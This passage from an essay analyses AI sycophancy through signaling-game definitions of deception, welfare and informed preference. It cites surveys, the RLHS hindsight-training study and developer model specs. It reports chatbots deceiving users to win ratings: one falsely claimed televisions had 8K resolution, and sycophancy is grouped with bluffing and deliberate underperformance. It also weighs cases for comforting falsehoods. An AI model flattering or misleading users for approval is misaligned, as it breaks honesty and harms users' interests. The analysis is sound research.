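The word "preference" can refer to several attitudes and choices, and one person may have them all at once. A user may give a flattering answer a thumbs-up, choose a blunt assistant over a flattering one, tell a survey that AI should always be truthful, and wish they cared less about praise.

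A user's ratings can conflict with their choice between assistants even when the user isn't confused. The shop user who knows the chatbot's habits will rate agreement higher when their plan is flawed, because it pleases them more than the truth would. But if the same user has to choose an assistant before either of them has looked at the plan, the honest one offers as much satisfaction on average and more welfare, so a user who cares at all about welfare picks it. Developers who collect ratings and developers who let users choose between assistants would draw opposite conclusions about the same person.

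People's general statements about what they want from AI favor truth. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) analyzed instructions for an AI model that 1,500 crowdworkers in 75 countries had written in their own words for an earlier survey. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, followed by a category that combines helpfulness, friendship and love, at 23%. Nobody asked for less truthfulness, and 18% objected to an AI that is biased or tries to influence its users.

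The respondents meant different things by truth. Some wanted sources or expert consensus, others wanted every side of a question, and some wanted facts that people dislike hearing. A few knowingly asked for pretense. One wrote that although AI has no feelings, "a false compassion would go a long way". But a chatbot can feign sympathy without endorsing a false claim.

The 49% figure is rough because two people who coded the same sample of answers agreed only moderately. The answers were also short, so the survey mostly recorded what came to mind first. People may leave out what they take for granted, so the other 51% did not necessarily care less about truth.

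Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, pair this survey with an experiment in which 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of a chatbot. Average satisfaction was 3.76 out of 5 for the version told to put accuracy before agreement and 4.41 for the version with no special instructions. These ratings differ from the general wish people expressed in the survey, but they don't show that anyone preferred a false answer. The topics were matters of opinion, and the accurate version was also told to be direct and skip unnecessary praise, so its tone may have lowered its ratings.

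Ratings also do not rise without limit as flattery increases. Naveed and Fain found no significant gain from making the chatbot more sycophantic than it already was. Conlon and Schwardmann asked people how useful and enjoyable they had found whole conversations, which is closer to choosing between assistants than giving one answer a thumbs-up. They too found no demand for more sycophancy than the ordinary chatbot offered, but they point out that people might still like the amount they already get.

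A modeler who says that payoffs follow preferences therefore still has to choose which preference to use. If it is the thumbs-up, flattery harms no one. If it is the general statement, flattery denies many people what they most often asked for. All four also leave out the user's ranking of outcomes. The shop user would rather have a working shop than lose their savings, and the payoffs of 10, 4, 0 and 8 that stood for welfare could equally stand for that ranking. They are also the payoffs that predict when the user will proceed. The argument from prediction therefore supports payoffs under which the flattery does harm, and only the argument from comforting beliefs supports payoffs under which it does not.

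### A preference that rests on a false belief

A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise for a flawed plan usually believes the praise. The rating then depends on a false belief that the flattery produced, and the user would not give it if they knew the truth. Counting the rating as proof that the user was not harmed treats the deception as harmless because it worked.

Sugden accepts part of this objection. He discusses an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, in which Norma chooses between a yellow box of pears and a red box of apples. She misremembers what she was told, thinks the yellow box holds bananas, and takes it. She would have taken the red one if she had looked inside. Sugden grants that there may be nothing wrong with treating the red box as better for her. Some raters make the same kind of mistake. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale checked the facts in 50 conversations from the same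 survey project and found two in which the user had picked the answer with the most errors.

Sugden replies that few cases are as clear as Norma's. Bernheim and two colleagues asked people to value the same investment under two descriptions. For example, a $100 investment could be described as earning 7% a year for ten years or as paying out $197 after ten years. People who don't understand compound interest may value the two differently, and the researchers treated the valuation based on the payout as correct. Sugden objects that both descriptions are true and that neither is more correct, just as one language is no more correct than another. An ordinary person doesn't first work out the facts and then apply their tastes, so there may be no separate factual error for an expert to remove.

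This justifies some flattery but not the central case. Whether a first novel shows promise may be a question like the valuation of the investment, with no answer independent of the reader's tastes. Whether the shop's plan contains a flaw is more like the question of what is in a box, because it has a factual answer, which the chatbot knows. A signaling game about a claim that is true or false models this second kind of question.

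A defender of the preference view can still point to the café owner who would rather not look, because correcting that owner's belief overrides the preference. Sugden's approach suggests a way to respect the owner's wish without trusting every thumbs-up. He allows policies that correct people's errors if those people acknowledge the errors. Most consumers would admit that they don't read the small print in insurance contracts, so they might welcome a regulator who makes the important clauses stand out. But he doubts that car buyers think they neglect fuel costs, and without their agreement he sees no such case for fuel-economy rules.

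A developer could put the same question to chatbot users by telling them that people tend to rate agreeable answers highly and asking whether they want an assistant that corrects for this. Users who say yes have consented to hear bad news, while the rest have knowingly asked for comfort. This approach relies on actual consent, whereas an appeal to informed preference relies on what users would want if they knew more.

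### A preference that the person later rejects

People can also regret a choice they made with all the facts. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host might refill the bowl because the guest likes chips, while the guest hopes someone will take the bowl away. They argue that online platforms, even those that want their users to be happy, make the host's mistake when they infer what people want from what people do.

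Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each item on the platform, the impulsive self moves the user on to the next one with probability p. Otherwise, the reflective self decides whether to stay. As an invented example, suppose the reflective self wants ten items on average, each worth 1.5, and every item takes time worth 1. If p is 0.5, the user also sees one unwanted item on average, so the session averages 11 items and the net gain is 4. If the platform switches to more tempting content and p rises to 0.8, the session grows to 14 items and the gain shrinks to 1. At 0.9 the user would lose 4, so the reflective self, which can foresee this, stops visiting.

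A platform that tracks only session length would see the increase from 11 to 14 items as good news until its users left. Better content would also lengthen sessions, but it would make people happier, so the platform can't tell from session length alone whether its content has improved. A thumbs-up has the same weakness if people enjoy praise in the moment and resent it the next morning.

Kleinberg and colleagues treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, though they acknowledge that one could instead say the person has two inconsistent sets of preferences. Sugden would ask why the later judgment should win. A novelist who curses the chatbot's encouragement on the day a rejection letter arrives is also judging from within a context, and might feel differently a year later while writing a second book. Kleinberg and colleagues also do not condemn everything that appeals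 to impulse. In their example, a host can refill the salad without worrying and need not ban the chips. Some encouragement may be like the salad, appealing on impulse and still welcome on reflection.

Sugden's position is weakest where people recognize the conflict themselves, and he concedes that he may have been too casual in doubting how often they do. He adapts an example from Malte Dold and Mario Rizzo, whose *Taking psychology seriously* argues that his focus on opportunity takes too little from psychology. The residents of a small town may each wish they could stay away from a new hypermarket but find its prices and range impossible to resist, so they might want to restrict their own future options.

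A chatbot user can do something similar by telling the chatbot in January to be harsh about business plans. The same user might then give its flattery a thumbs-up in March. The user chose both the instruction and the rating, and neither comes from an outsider's idea of a good life. If the payoffs follow the instruction, the flattery harms the user even on the preference view.

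## The view that payoffs should follow the receiver's interests

The fork-tailed drongo, a bird that feeds near meerkats, sometimes gives an alarm call when no predator is nearby. The meerkats run, and the drongo takes the food they leave behind. Birch uses the drongo as a standard case of animal deception. His survey of definitions begins with one from the biologists John Maynard Smith and David Harper in 2003. On their account, receivers usually gain by responding to a signal as they do, but deception can occur if, in some other circumstance, the same response "benefits the sender at the receiver's expense". Birch reads "expense" as lost fitness. A meerkat that loses a meal has a slightly lower chance of surviving and breeding, whether or not it notices or minds the loss. If meerkats can feel relief, this one may be relieved to have escaped a hawk, but that relief doesn't count under the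 definition.

People who want receiver payoffs to follow interests would base a flattered user's payoff on what happened to the user, regardless of how the user felt about it. They can't measure this by fitness, as biologists do, because a couple who decide not to have children reduce their fitness to zero without making their lives worse. The measure for people has to be something else that they can lose without noticing.

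### Harm without hurt

The philosopher Joel Feinberg gave an account of interests in *Harm to Others*, his 1984 book on what the criminal law may forbid. In his sense, harming a person means setting back one of their interests. A person has an interest in anything they have a stake in, so that they gain or lose as it does well or badly. Nearly everyone has a stake in their health and in having enough money to live on. Other stakes depend on the person's own aims, such as building a house or writing a book. Feinberg did not count passing pain or disappointment as harm if it leaves the person's interests unaffected. He also held that people can be harmed without knowing it, as when a libel about them circulates far away.

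In these terms, a user who hears that their plan has a flaw is usually hurt but not harmed. If they are wrongly told it has none, they are harmed, but they aren't hurt until the money runs out. In the shop game, a user who proceeds with a flawed plan ends up with 0 instead of 8, and giving a thumbs-up doesn't restore any of their savings. The agreement therefore meets the harm clause.

Feinberg used "harm" more narrowly when he discussed what the law should punish. In that sense, a setback to someone's interests is a harm only if it also wrongs them, and someone who freely accepts a known risk is not wronged. A signaling game doesn't represent consent. If a user tells a chatbot to be encouraging, forgets having done so, and invests their savings in a bad plan, the user's payoff in the game is a loss, though they may have nobody else to blame.

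Even if savings matter only because losing them makes people miserable, the flattery in the shop case still seems bad for the user when pleasure is added up over ten years instead of ten minutes. Whether things matter only through their effect on happiness makes a difference for falsehoods that never make anyone unhappy, such as praise that a novelist believes for life about a manuscript that stays in a drawer.

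In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you liked. You would float in a tank with electrodes on your brain, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend. Nozick expected people to refuse because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just have the experience of it. If he was right, a good life takes more than pleasure. But the machine is an imperfect model of flattery, since people who plug in know what they are choosing. The philosopher Shelly Kagan describes a closer case, in which a businessman dies content, believing that his family loves him and his firm is thriving, when in fact his wife was cheating on him and his partner was stealing from the firm. Many people think that his life went badly in some way, even though he never felt it.

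Such intuitions are weaker evidence than they look. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard reversed Nozick's case by asking people to suppose that they were already in the machine and could leave. Roughly half chose to stay, so some of the reluctance to plug in may be attachment to the life one already has. The finding doesn't change the shop user's loss, but it makes it harder to insist that the contented novelist has lost anything. A modeler who still counts a loss for the novelist needs a belief-based payoff, as does a modeler who counts satisfaction, but one in which confidence in a falsehood lowers the payoff instead of raising it.

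### What developers state as their aim

Anthropic uses a long statement of intended values to train its chatbot Claude. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists five things for Claude to attend to when it helps someone, including what the person is asking for right now, the goals behind the request, and the person's right to make decisions about their own life. The last is wellbeing, described as "giving appropriate weight to the long-term flourishing of the user". Concern for wellbeing is also the stated reason for avoiding sycophancy.

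Askell and colleagues offer two ways to tell what serves a user in the long run. One is to ask whether a person "would endorse on reflection" the way they rely on Claude. Someone who asks for code, for instance, may not want to learn how to write it. The other is to draw on "humanity's accumulated wisdom" about being a good presence in someone's life, which treats flattery as corrosive and moralizing as disrespectful. The two tests could give different answers about the café owner, who might on reflection endorse a few weeks of false hope. But they also want care for users to stop short of dishonesty, which rules out the false yes even if the owner would endorse it.

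They advise that if a user wants a bug fixed by a method that looks wrong, Claude can raise its concerns and should then try to do the job the user's way. This suggests a chatbot might handle the shop by naming the flaw in the plan, then helping with the launch if the user still wants to go ahead.

In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) wrote that "the assistant exists to help the user, not flatter them". It also ranked possible answers from best to worst: confident and right, hedged and right, no answer, hedged and wrong, confident and wrong. If the ranking is treated as a set of receiver payoffs, the payoffs depend on accuracy and not on how pleased the user is, so confident agreement with a user who is wrong gives the user a lower payoff than no answer.

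The 2025 version also prohibits white lies. In one example, a user who has cheated on a girlfriend asks whether she will ever forgive them. The approved answer says that nobody can predict this, and offers sympathy and some ideas for rebuilding trust. OpenAI marks "I'm sure she'll forgive you" as a violation. The approved answer gives the user some comfort while keeping their beliefs in line with the evidence. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe similar guidance from the same month for users who show signs of delusion, under which models should acknowledge the feelings without reinforcing the belief.

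The rules against lying and sycophancy are defaults. A user can override them by asking outright for encouragement, but the chatbot may not guess from the user's mood that they would like a lie. This resembles the consent that Sugden asks for before anyone corrects people's errors. But a company that builds an app on OpenAI's model can also override the rules, and then the user may hear a falsehood they didn't ask for. OpenAI notes only that misleading others in this way may break its usage policies.

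OpenAI's current Model Spec, from October 2026, arranges its guidance around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) judged the old and new texts similar in philosophy and in practice. Another of the five values is human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. That definition would count the shop user's loss, which Sugden's focus on options missed.

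A company can hold these aims and still train on ratings that work against them. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers mostly do this, and that each should offer at least one mode trained and tested for users' long-term well-being. They define well-being as how far a conversation supports "longer-horizon functioning and life outcomes", beyond its effect on the user's mood. Users would opt in and choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks the problem through with them, or a coach that challenges them. The coach would briefly explain any pushback, based on the evidence or the user's stated goals, and the user could overrule it. Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary ratings for jobs like coding and summarizing, where people can judge the result at once. Their proposal is narrower than the companies'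 statements but more specific about what would have to change in training.

### The user's own judgment, better informed

Users who opt in choose the coach themselves, but that doesn't settle what the coach should count as good for them. Sugden and other critics of paternalism doubt that anyone can judge that for someone else. Anderson and colleagues concede that even an optional mode can steer people through its defaults and labels. The best-known philosophical reply leaves the judgment with the user and changes only what the user knows.

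The economist John Harsanyi gave a version of this view in 1977. He held that a person's own preferences are the final standard of what is good for them, a principle he called preference autonomy. But he separated the preferences people show in their behavior from their true preferences, which are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a fit state of mind to choose. A user who gives a thumbs-up to praise of a flawed plan shows a preference in behavior, but would want to revise the plan if told about the flaw.

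Harsanyi's version has trouble with needs that come from ignorance. A lost tourist needs a map, but would not want one if he knew every street in the city. In 1986 the philosopher Peter Railton avoided this problem by treating the informed person as an adviser. His example is Lonnie, a dehydrated traveler who feels ill and craves a glass of milk, which would make him feel worse. If Lonnie knew this, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. On Railton's account, what is good for you is what a fully informed version of you would want for your actual, less informed self.

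This view keeps the user's tastes in the payoffs. The impatient shop user gets 2 extra points from opening this season. If the plan is seriously flawed, opening now brings a total of 2 and revising brings 8, so the informed adviser wants the user to revise. If the flaw were small enough for opening now to bring 7 before the bonus, the total would be 9 and the adviser would recommend opening. An outsider who thought the impatience foolish and ignored the bonus would still recommend revising, and on this view would be wrong.

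In 1994 the philosopher David Sobel asked whether anyone could be fully informed about the lives open to them. To compare life in an Amish community with life in a city, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and part of the experience of Amish life is not knowing much about the city. Sobel also pointed out that an adviser with perfect knowledge might regard the actual person's life much as we would regard life after severe brain damage, and might not want it to go on. A year later the philosopher Connie Rosati argued that so much information could change a person's character. The adviser would then in effect be somebody else, and it is unclear why that person's wishes should have authority over mine.

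Both objections are strong against an adviser who compares whole lives, but weaker when a chatbot has one fact to add. A shop owner who learns something unwelcome about the lease is recognizably the same shop owner, and can take over the adviser's job as soon as someone explains the problem. A first novel is a harder case, because the novelist might need years of reading to see what is wrong with it, and that reading would also change what they want to write.

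Someone still has to choose the facts that inform the user's preferences, and that choice can change the preferences. The prosecutor in Kamenica and Gentzkow's example influences the judge without lying. A chatbot could mention the flaw in a user's plan to open a shop among five encouraging truths, or report only that many new shops close, and the user would form different informed preferences in each case. Harsanyi's phrase "relevant facts" does not settle which report is right. If a developer decides, the developer keeps some of the influence that the theory was meant to give the user.

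### When the truth destroys the comfort

Comforting beliefs pose a special problem for informed preference. The café owner who hopes for a yes wants reassurance that only an uninformed person can have. In Harsanyi's version, we give the owner the facts and then ask what they want. This excludes reassurance without weighing its value, because reassurance can't comfort someone who knows better. Railton's version lets us weigh it, because the informed owner can still want the uninformed owner to have the reassurance, even though the informed owner can't enjoy it.

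An adviser who knows about the flaw in the shop plan faces the same trade-off as the modeler who mixed welfare and satisfaction, and approves of the flattery if welfare has a weight below 3/7. Informed preference therefore doesn't determine how much comfort is worth, but it does require that the user's informed self set the weight, instead of the modeler or the developer.

Some comforting falsehoods are easy to justify. Suppose the café is certain to close in the autumn, and nothing the owner does now will change the debts or the date. The owner's welfare is then the same whether or not the adviser tells the truth, so an adviser who gives any weight to satisfaction will prefer the falsehood that gives the owner a hopeful summer. Because the owner gains from the falsehood, Skyrms's definition doesn't count it as deception. Only an adviser who values true belief for its own sake would object.

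Suppose the owner knows that the chatbot works this way, and that half of such cafés are sound, a quarter have a problem the owner can fix and a quarter are past saving. The chatbot warns the owners who can act and reassures the rest. A reassured owner should then assign a probability of 2/3 to the café being sound. The rule does not reduce welfare, because everyone who could use the bad news gets it. On average, it adds no satisfaction if satisfaction is proportional to credence, but it adds some if satisfaction is concave in credence. This is about the strongest case for comforting falsehood, and it requires a chatbot that can tell a hopeless café from one in trouble.

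People at risk of Huntington's disease face a real choice of this sort. A child of an affected parent has an even chance of inheriting the gene, and nearly everyone who inherits the typical form eventually becomes ill, most often in middle age. In a 2013 study of at-risk people by Emily Oster, Ira Shoulson and Ray Dorsey, few had taken the predictive test before symptoms appeared. Untested people were optimistic about their health and made decisions, such as when to retire, as if they did not have the disease, while people with a confirmed diagnosis decided quite differently. Oster and her coauthors explain this with Brunnermeier and Parker's model of optimism. People were also more likely to get tested as their risk rose, which fits the model, because optimism is more likely to lead to bad decisions when the risk is higher.

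An informed adviser to someone who carries the gene would weigh the harm of not knowing against years of ordinary life without dread. The findings on retirement suggest that not knowing does some harm, since a person who knew might stop work early and travel while they could. The harm may be smaller than it looks, because people who seek a diagnosis probably differ from those who don't in other ways, including their symptoms. No treatment could slow the disease when Oster and her coauthors wrote, and if knowing would not change the person's plans, the adviser might well prefer not to tell them. An effective treatment could reverse that preference.

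But an adviser who knows that the person does not carry the gene will want to tell them at once. If advisers shared only good news, the person could infer bad news from silence, so the adviser has to choose a rule that doesn't depend on the result. When choosing such a rule, the adviser knows little that the person deciding about the test doesn't already know. Someone who understands the disease and declines the test has come close to making the informed choice themselves.

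That choice permits silence but not a false all-clear. Someone who declines the test can still take it next year, for example before having children, but a false all-clear from their doctor would remove their reason to. A chatbot can respect the café owner's wish not to look, without giving a false yes, by asking whether they want an estimate before giving one.

### Ratings given after the consequences

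Developers can't train a chatbot on the verdicts of ideal advisers, but they could ask people to rate advice after seeing how it turned out. Waiting is slow, and letting raters suffer real losses to collect those ratings would be unethical. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a substitute in which a language model simulates the consequences.

In Liang and colleagues' main experiment, a chatbot advised simulated customers, who could choose one of three products or buy nothing. A customer might need a television with 8K resolution, for example. The chatbot could see a table of prices and features, but the customer could not see the features. A larger language model played the customer and rated the conversations by comparing them in pairs. Under ordinary training, it rated each conversation as soon as it ended. In the hindsight version, it first simulated the purchase and what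 the customer found out afterward, such as whether the television had the resolution they needed. Liang and colleagues repeated the experiment with restaurant recommendations and advice on courses, and collected 11,000 comparisons for each task.

They scored outcomes separately from ratings. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so a customer who paid $500 for a suitable product when one was available for $400 scored 0.8.

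When training used immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the outcome score fell below zero, meaning that customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the chatbot claimed that two of three televisions had 8K resolution when none did. With hindsight ratings, satisfaction and outcomes rose together, and the chatbot correctly said that no television qualified. Hindsight training on the shopping task alone also improved scores on general tests of truthfulness, while training on immediate ratings lowered them. In an online study by Liang and colleagues, human participants also got better outcomes and reported more satisfaction with the hindsight-trained chatbot.

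Suppose a rater in the shop game takes no pleasure in praise and scores an answer purely by the welfare they expect from it. If they trust the chatbot, they expect 10 after hearing agreement and 8 after hearing about the flaw, so immediate ratings reward false agreement. After the shop has failed, the same rater, with the same values, gives the agreement 0 and the correction 8. Liang and colleagues trace the problem to the prediction behind the immediate rating, which the chatbot's words can inflate. A simulated outcome may be wrong, but the chatbot can't bias it in its own favor by sounding optimistic.

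Raters who know how often the chatbot praises flawed plans would limit the damage even without hindsight. If it praises a share q of those plans, the expected value of agreement is 10/(1 + q), which is more than 8 only while q is below 1/4. Training on their ratings would stop adding flattery once the chatbot praised a quarter of flawed plans, while training on hindsight ratings would push the share toward zero.

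The televisions were an easy test, because a television either has 8K resolution or doesn't. Judging how a shop would have done with a better plan means guessing about years of trade. A bad plan also sometimes succeeds by luck, and a rater who sees the success will reward the praise for the plan. Running many simulations evens out luck if the simulator gets the odds right, but it doesn't correct a bias in the simulator. A simulator that had learned about small businesses mainly from success stories would make flattery look like good advice. Most of the raters in these experiments were also language models.

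Later in 2025 Liang and other coauthors published *Machine Bullshit*, which found that training on immediate ratings made models more indifferent to whether their claims were true. In 2026 Anderson and colleagues still described using longer-term signals as future work for the field. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone whose romantic interest is unclear. Telling the user that the other person is probably just busy may be reasonable on any given day, but over several weeks it can delay an honest look at the situation, and a rating of any single answer won't reflect that delay.

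Anderson and colleagues suggest three remedies, each needing more resources than the last. The first scores each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user live with uncertainty. The second trains a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The third compares whole conversations by how clear or regretful people feel later, which requires contacting them again after days or weeks. The researchers accept that such follow-ups are noisy and raise privacy concerns, and want them to be voluntary and to collect as little data as possible.

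Asking people later can also miss harms they never discover. Anderson and colleagues recommend questionnaires that include the Satisfaction with Life Scale, which asks people how far they agree with statements such as that their life is close to their ideal. Kagan's businessman would have scored near the top. Measuring regret has the same weakness, because people can feel it only if they find out what went wrong. A user who blames the weather for the failed shop may still speak well of the chatbot two years later. A simulator can show a rater things that the real user would never have learned. Liang and colleagues tried giving raters either the limited information a real customer might get or full information. Limited information narrowed the gap between satisfaction and outcomes, and full information brought the two into line.

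## Definitions of deception that do not require harm

The preference view and the interest view both keep the harm clause but disagree about what the receiver's payoffs should measure. On a third position, which drops the clause, a signal is deceptive if it misleads the receiver and benefits the sender. In the shop game, praise for a flawed plan lowers the user's credence in a flaw from 1/2 to 1/3 and raises the chatbot's payoff from 2 to 10. The praise is therefore deceptive under this definition, however much weight the modeler gives to the user's satisfaction.

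### Reasons for dropping the clause

Fallis and Lewis object that a definition of deception that requires harm excludes deceiving people for their own good. People tell white lies to spare others embarrassment or upsetting news, and these lies still seem deceptive even when everyone is better off.

Proponents of definitions that do not require harm emphasize that the sender's benefit explains why it keeps sending a misleading signal, while the receiver's loss does not. A drongo gives false alarms because it gets the food that meerkats leave behind, and it would do the same if the meerkats had already eaten their fill. Training on immediate ratings is similar, since a shop owner's approval raises a chatbot's score whether or not the shop later fails.

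A harm clause can still be useful even if it explains nothing. Birch points out that Maynard Smith and Harper's definition would be "far too permissive" without one, because any signal that helped both parties in two different situations would qualify. Skyrms's definition also needs the clause, because his test counts the shared call of the terrestrial and amphibious females as misinformation. Fallis and Lewis can omit it because their accuracy test does not. Anyone else who drops the clause needs another way to distinguish deception from helpful vagueness.

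According to Birch, Skyrms thought the choice of definition mattered little, and suggested calling deception strong if it makes the receiver worse off and weak otherwise.

Artiga and Paternotte (2017), in *Deception*, want to remove the sender's benefit from the definition as well. They give the example of Yeroen, a chimpanzee at Arnhem Zoo who hurt his hand in a fight with another male, Nikkie, and afterwards limped only when Nikkie was around. If the limp kept Nikkie from attacking, most people would call it deception without checking whether Nikkie lost anything by holding back. They also cite an experiment by Sanjiv Erat and Uri Gneezy in which a fair number of people told lies that cost them a little and helped someone else a lot. But Artiga and Paternotte found no animal that gains from being deceived, and had to make up examples.

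Birch found a likely case of deception that does not harm the receiver in the pied babbler, a bird of southern Africa. Adults purr when they feed their young, and the nestlings learn to associate the call with food. In the days after the young leave the nest, adults also purr just after an alarm call, when they have no food to offer. The fledglings come toward the sound and so move away from the predator. Birch wants the definition of deception to include such cases because a biologist who believes that deception must harm the receiver will not look for them. He gives little weight to everyday intuitions about white lies. The researchers who described the babblers' call never used the word "deception" for it.

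### What takes the place of harm

In 2005, the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki defined deception without requiring harm. Under their definition, deception occurs when three conditions hold: a receiver registers something, Y, from a signaler; the receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaler and would be appropriate if Y meant X; and X is not the case. In the shop game, Y is the chatbot's agreement, X is that the plan is sound, and the response is going ahead with the plan.

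*Alignment of Language Agents* (Kenton, Everitt and colleagues, 2021) adapts this definition to language models and adds that the receiver may register the withholding of a signal as well as a signal. Searcy and Nowicki had left silence out because withholding signals mostly comes up among cooperating animals, and they were studying fights and courtship, where nobody expects cooperation. Kenton and colleagues include it because they want AI to cooperate with people. Suppose the shop user asks only for a launch schedule, and the chatbot notices the flaw but writes the schedule without mentioning it. If the user takes the silence to mean that nothing is wrong and opens the shop, that can be deception. Fallis and Lewis would first ask whether the silence made the user's beliefs less accurate. If it did not, they would say that the chatbot had only kept the user in the dark.

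Kenton and colleagues measure the sender's benefit as lower loss or higher reward, the numbers that training is meant to improve. Developers can measure these directly, whereas biologists have to estimate an animal's fitness. Requiring a benefit also separates deception from error, which matters because developers can discourage deception by changing what they reward, while errors have too many causes for a single remedy. White lies count as deception because Kenton and colleagues would rather know whether an AI's statements are true, even when an untruth would help the listener, and they expect that an AI can usually help people without one. This gives developers a reason to want a broad definition, but it doesn't establish whether white lies cause harm.

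In *AI Deception*, a survey of the field, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2025) define a signal as deceptive if it meets three conditions. The receiver's action benefits the signaler or could do so, perhaps indirectly or far in the future. The action is a rational response to the belief the receiver forms, allowing for the limits of human reasoning. The receiver's belief, even if true, does not match the signaler's.

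The last condition has odd results for chatbots. Suppose a chatbot wrongly judges a sound plan to be flawed but praises it anyway. The user ends up with a true belief, yet the chatbot counts as having deceived them. If the chatbot has no view, or shares the user's mistake, its false agreement does not count as deception. A model that gives the right answer and drops it when the user pushes back has at least shown that it could produce a different answer, but it is hard to tell what it believes at that point.

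Chen and colleagues classify sycophancy as a form of deception, together with bluffing and deliberate underperformance. They use three signs to tell deception from error. The false answer becomes more likely as the reward for it increases, it recurs in similar situations, and changing it changes what the receiver believes and does. Sycophancy that training has reinforced should show the first two signs. The third depends on the user, so not all sycophancy meets their definition of deception.

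Birch's own definition has no clause about the sender's benefit or the receiver's harm. A signal S, sent in a state of the world X, is deceptive if and only if it meets four conditions:

- Sending S in X elicits some behavior B in the receiver.
- S elicits B in X not because B benefits receivers in X, but because B benefits the receiver in some other state, X′, and S makes X′ more probable.
- The sender sends S in X as part of a strategy.
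- Selection has maintained that strategy at least partly because of the payoffs that result when receivers do B in X. These payoffs may go to either party.

The second condition separates deceptive signals from others, as harm did for Maynard Smith and Harper. A male firefly approaches the flash of a *Photuris* female because approaching benefits him when the flash comes from a mate, so the flash is deceptive. A fledgling babbler comes to the purr because purring usually means food, so the purr is also deceptive, although it may save the fledgling's life. The male who hears the shared call goes to the beach because going there benefits him with either type of female, so that call is not deceptive.

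### The four receivers again

The novelist who knows that the manuscript is bad, and presses thumbs-up because praise is pleasant, should not count as deceived under any of these definitions. The praise has not changed the novelist's beliefs, and the thumbs-up does not depend on a higher chance that the manuscript is good. Searcy and Nowicki's wording still counts this as deception, because the thumbs-up benefits the chatbot, it would be appropriate if the praise meant that the manuscript was good, and the manuscript is not good. Birch criticizes this looseness with the example of an animal that flees when it hears an alarm call. Fleeing would be appropriate if the call meant that a carload of poachers was coming, but the absence of poachers does not make the call deceptive. The definition works only if it requires that the receiver respond because they take the signal Y to mean X, and the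 version by Kenton and colleagues needs the same requirement.

The rater who misremembers a date and approves an answer that repeats the mistake is deceived under the definitions of Searcy and Nowicki and of Kenton and colleagues if the approval raises the chatbot's score. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, the rater is deceived only if the chatbot had the right date. Whether Birch's definition applies depends on why the rater approves. If the rater has learned to approve answers that look right because such answers are usually right and therefore useful, the false answer exploits that habit and is deceptive. But if the rater finds agreement rewarding in itself, the reward comes whether the date is right or wrong. The benefit in the actual state is then part of why the rater approves, so Birch's second condition fails.

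The receiver's payoffs therefore matter again in Birch's definition, but they now have to represent whatever taught the receiver to respond, rather than how much the receiver lost. Evidence could in principle show what that was. For example, one could tell raters that the chatbot's agreement no longer has anything to do with the truth. Raters who kept approving it would be responding to the pleasure of being agreed with, and those who stopped would have been relying on its accuracy.

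Artiga and Paternotte call a state deceptive if its function is to cause misinformation, or to keep someone from learning something, and it succeeds. A state's function is whatever effect explains why it exists. This definition raises the same question about the raters who trained the chatbot. Flattery exists in a trained chatbot because raters approved of it, so whether it deceives users would depend on why the raters approved. If they approved because it misled them, its function is to mislead, and it deceives the users who later believe it. If they were all like the novelist and simply enjoyed it, its function is to please, and it does not deceive even a user who believes every word.

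The café owner who hopes to hear that business will be fine by summer is the clearest example of how dropping the harm requirement changes what counts as deception. If the café is past saving, a false yes leaves the owner better off, so it is not deceptive under Skyrms's definition. It is deceptive under Kenton and colleagues' definition, even though the owner wanted to hear it, because the owner takes it to mean something false and rewards the chatbot for it. It is also deceptive under Chen and colleagues' definition, provided that the chatbot's own estimate was gloomier.

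Under Birch's definition, whether the café answer is deceptive depends on which response we examine. The owner's thanks fail the second condition because they come from relief, which the owner would feel whether the answer was true or false. Signing another year's lease meets that condition, because signing pays only if the business recovers. But the fourth condition requires that training has kept the flattery going because of that same behavior, and developers see the thanks and not the lease. This difficulty does not arise in the shop game, which assumes that pleased users go ahead with their plans. In practice, the behavior that sustains flattery may differ from the behavior that causes the harm, and then neither meets all four conditions. Counting the owner's increased confidence as the response would solve this, since that confidence leads to both the thanks and the lease, but Birch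 wrote the definition for animals that may have no beliefs.

The runner who asked for encouragement before the marathon is misled only after forgetting the request. The praise is then deceptive under the definitions of Searcy and Nowicki and of Kenton and colleagues as long as it benefits the chatbot, even though the runner consented earlier. Taken literally, Birch's definition doesn't count the praise as deceptive, because it uses objective probabilities, as Skyrms's does, and praise that follows every request doesn't change them. It needs the same amendment, with the receiver's confidence replacing objective probability.

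### Would the receiver stop listening?

Birch's definition depends on how the receiver came to respond. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing Skyrms's book in 2011, proposed considering instead what would happen if a use of the signal spread. He distinguishes uses that help keep the sender's and receiver's habits stable from those that, "if more common, would undermine" them, and counts the second kind as deceptive. Fallis and Lewis turn this idea into a test. They start with a signal that the sender sometimes sends in a given state, and suppose that the sender sends it in that state more and more often. If at some point the receiver would do better to respond differently, that use of the signal fails the test.

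In the shop game, the user does better by revising every plan if the chatbot praises more than three-quarters of the flawed ones. Praising flawed plans therefore counts as deceptive under the test, which doesn't require deciding whether a particular user was harmed.

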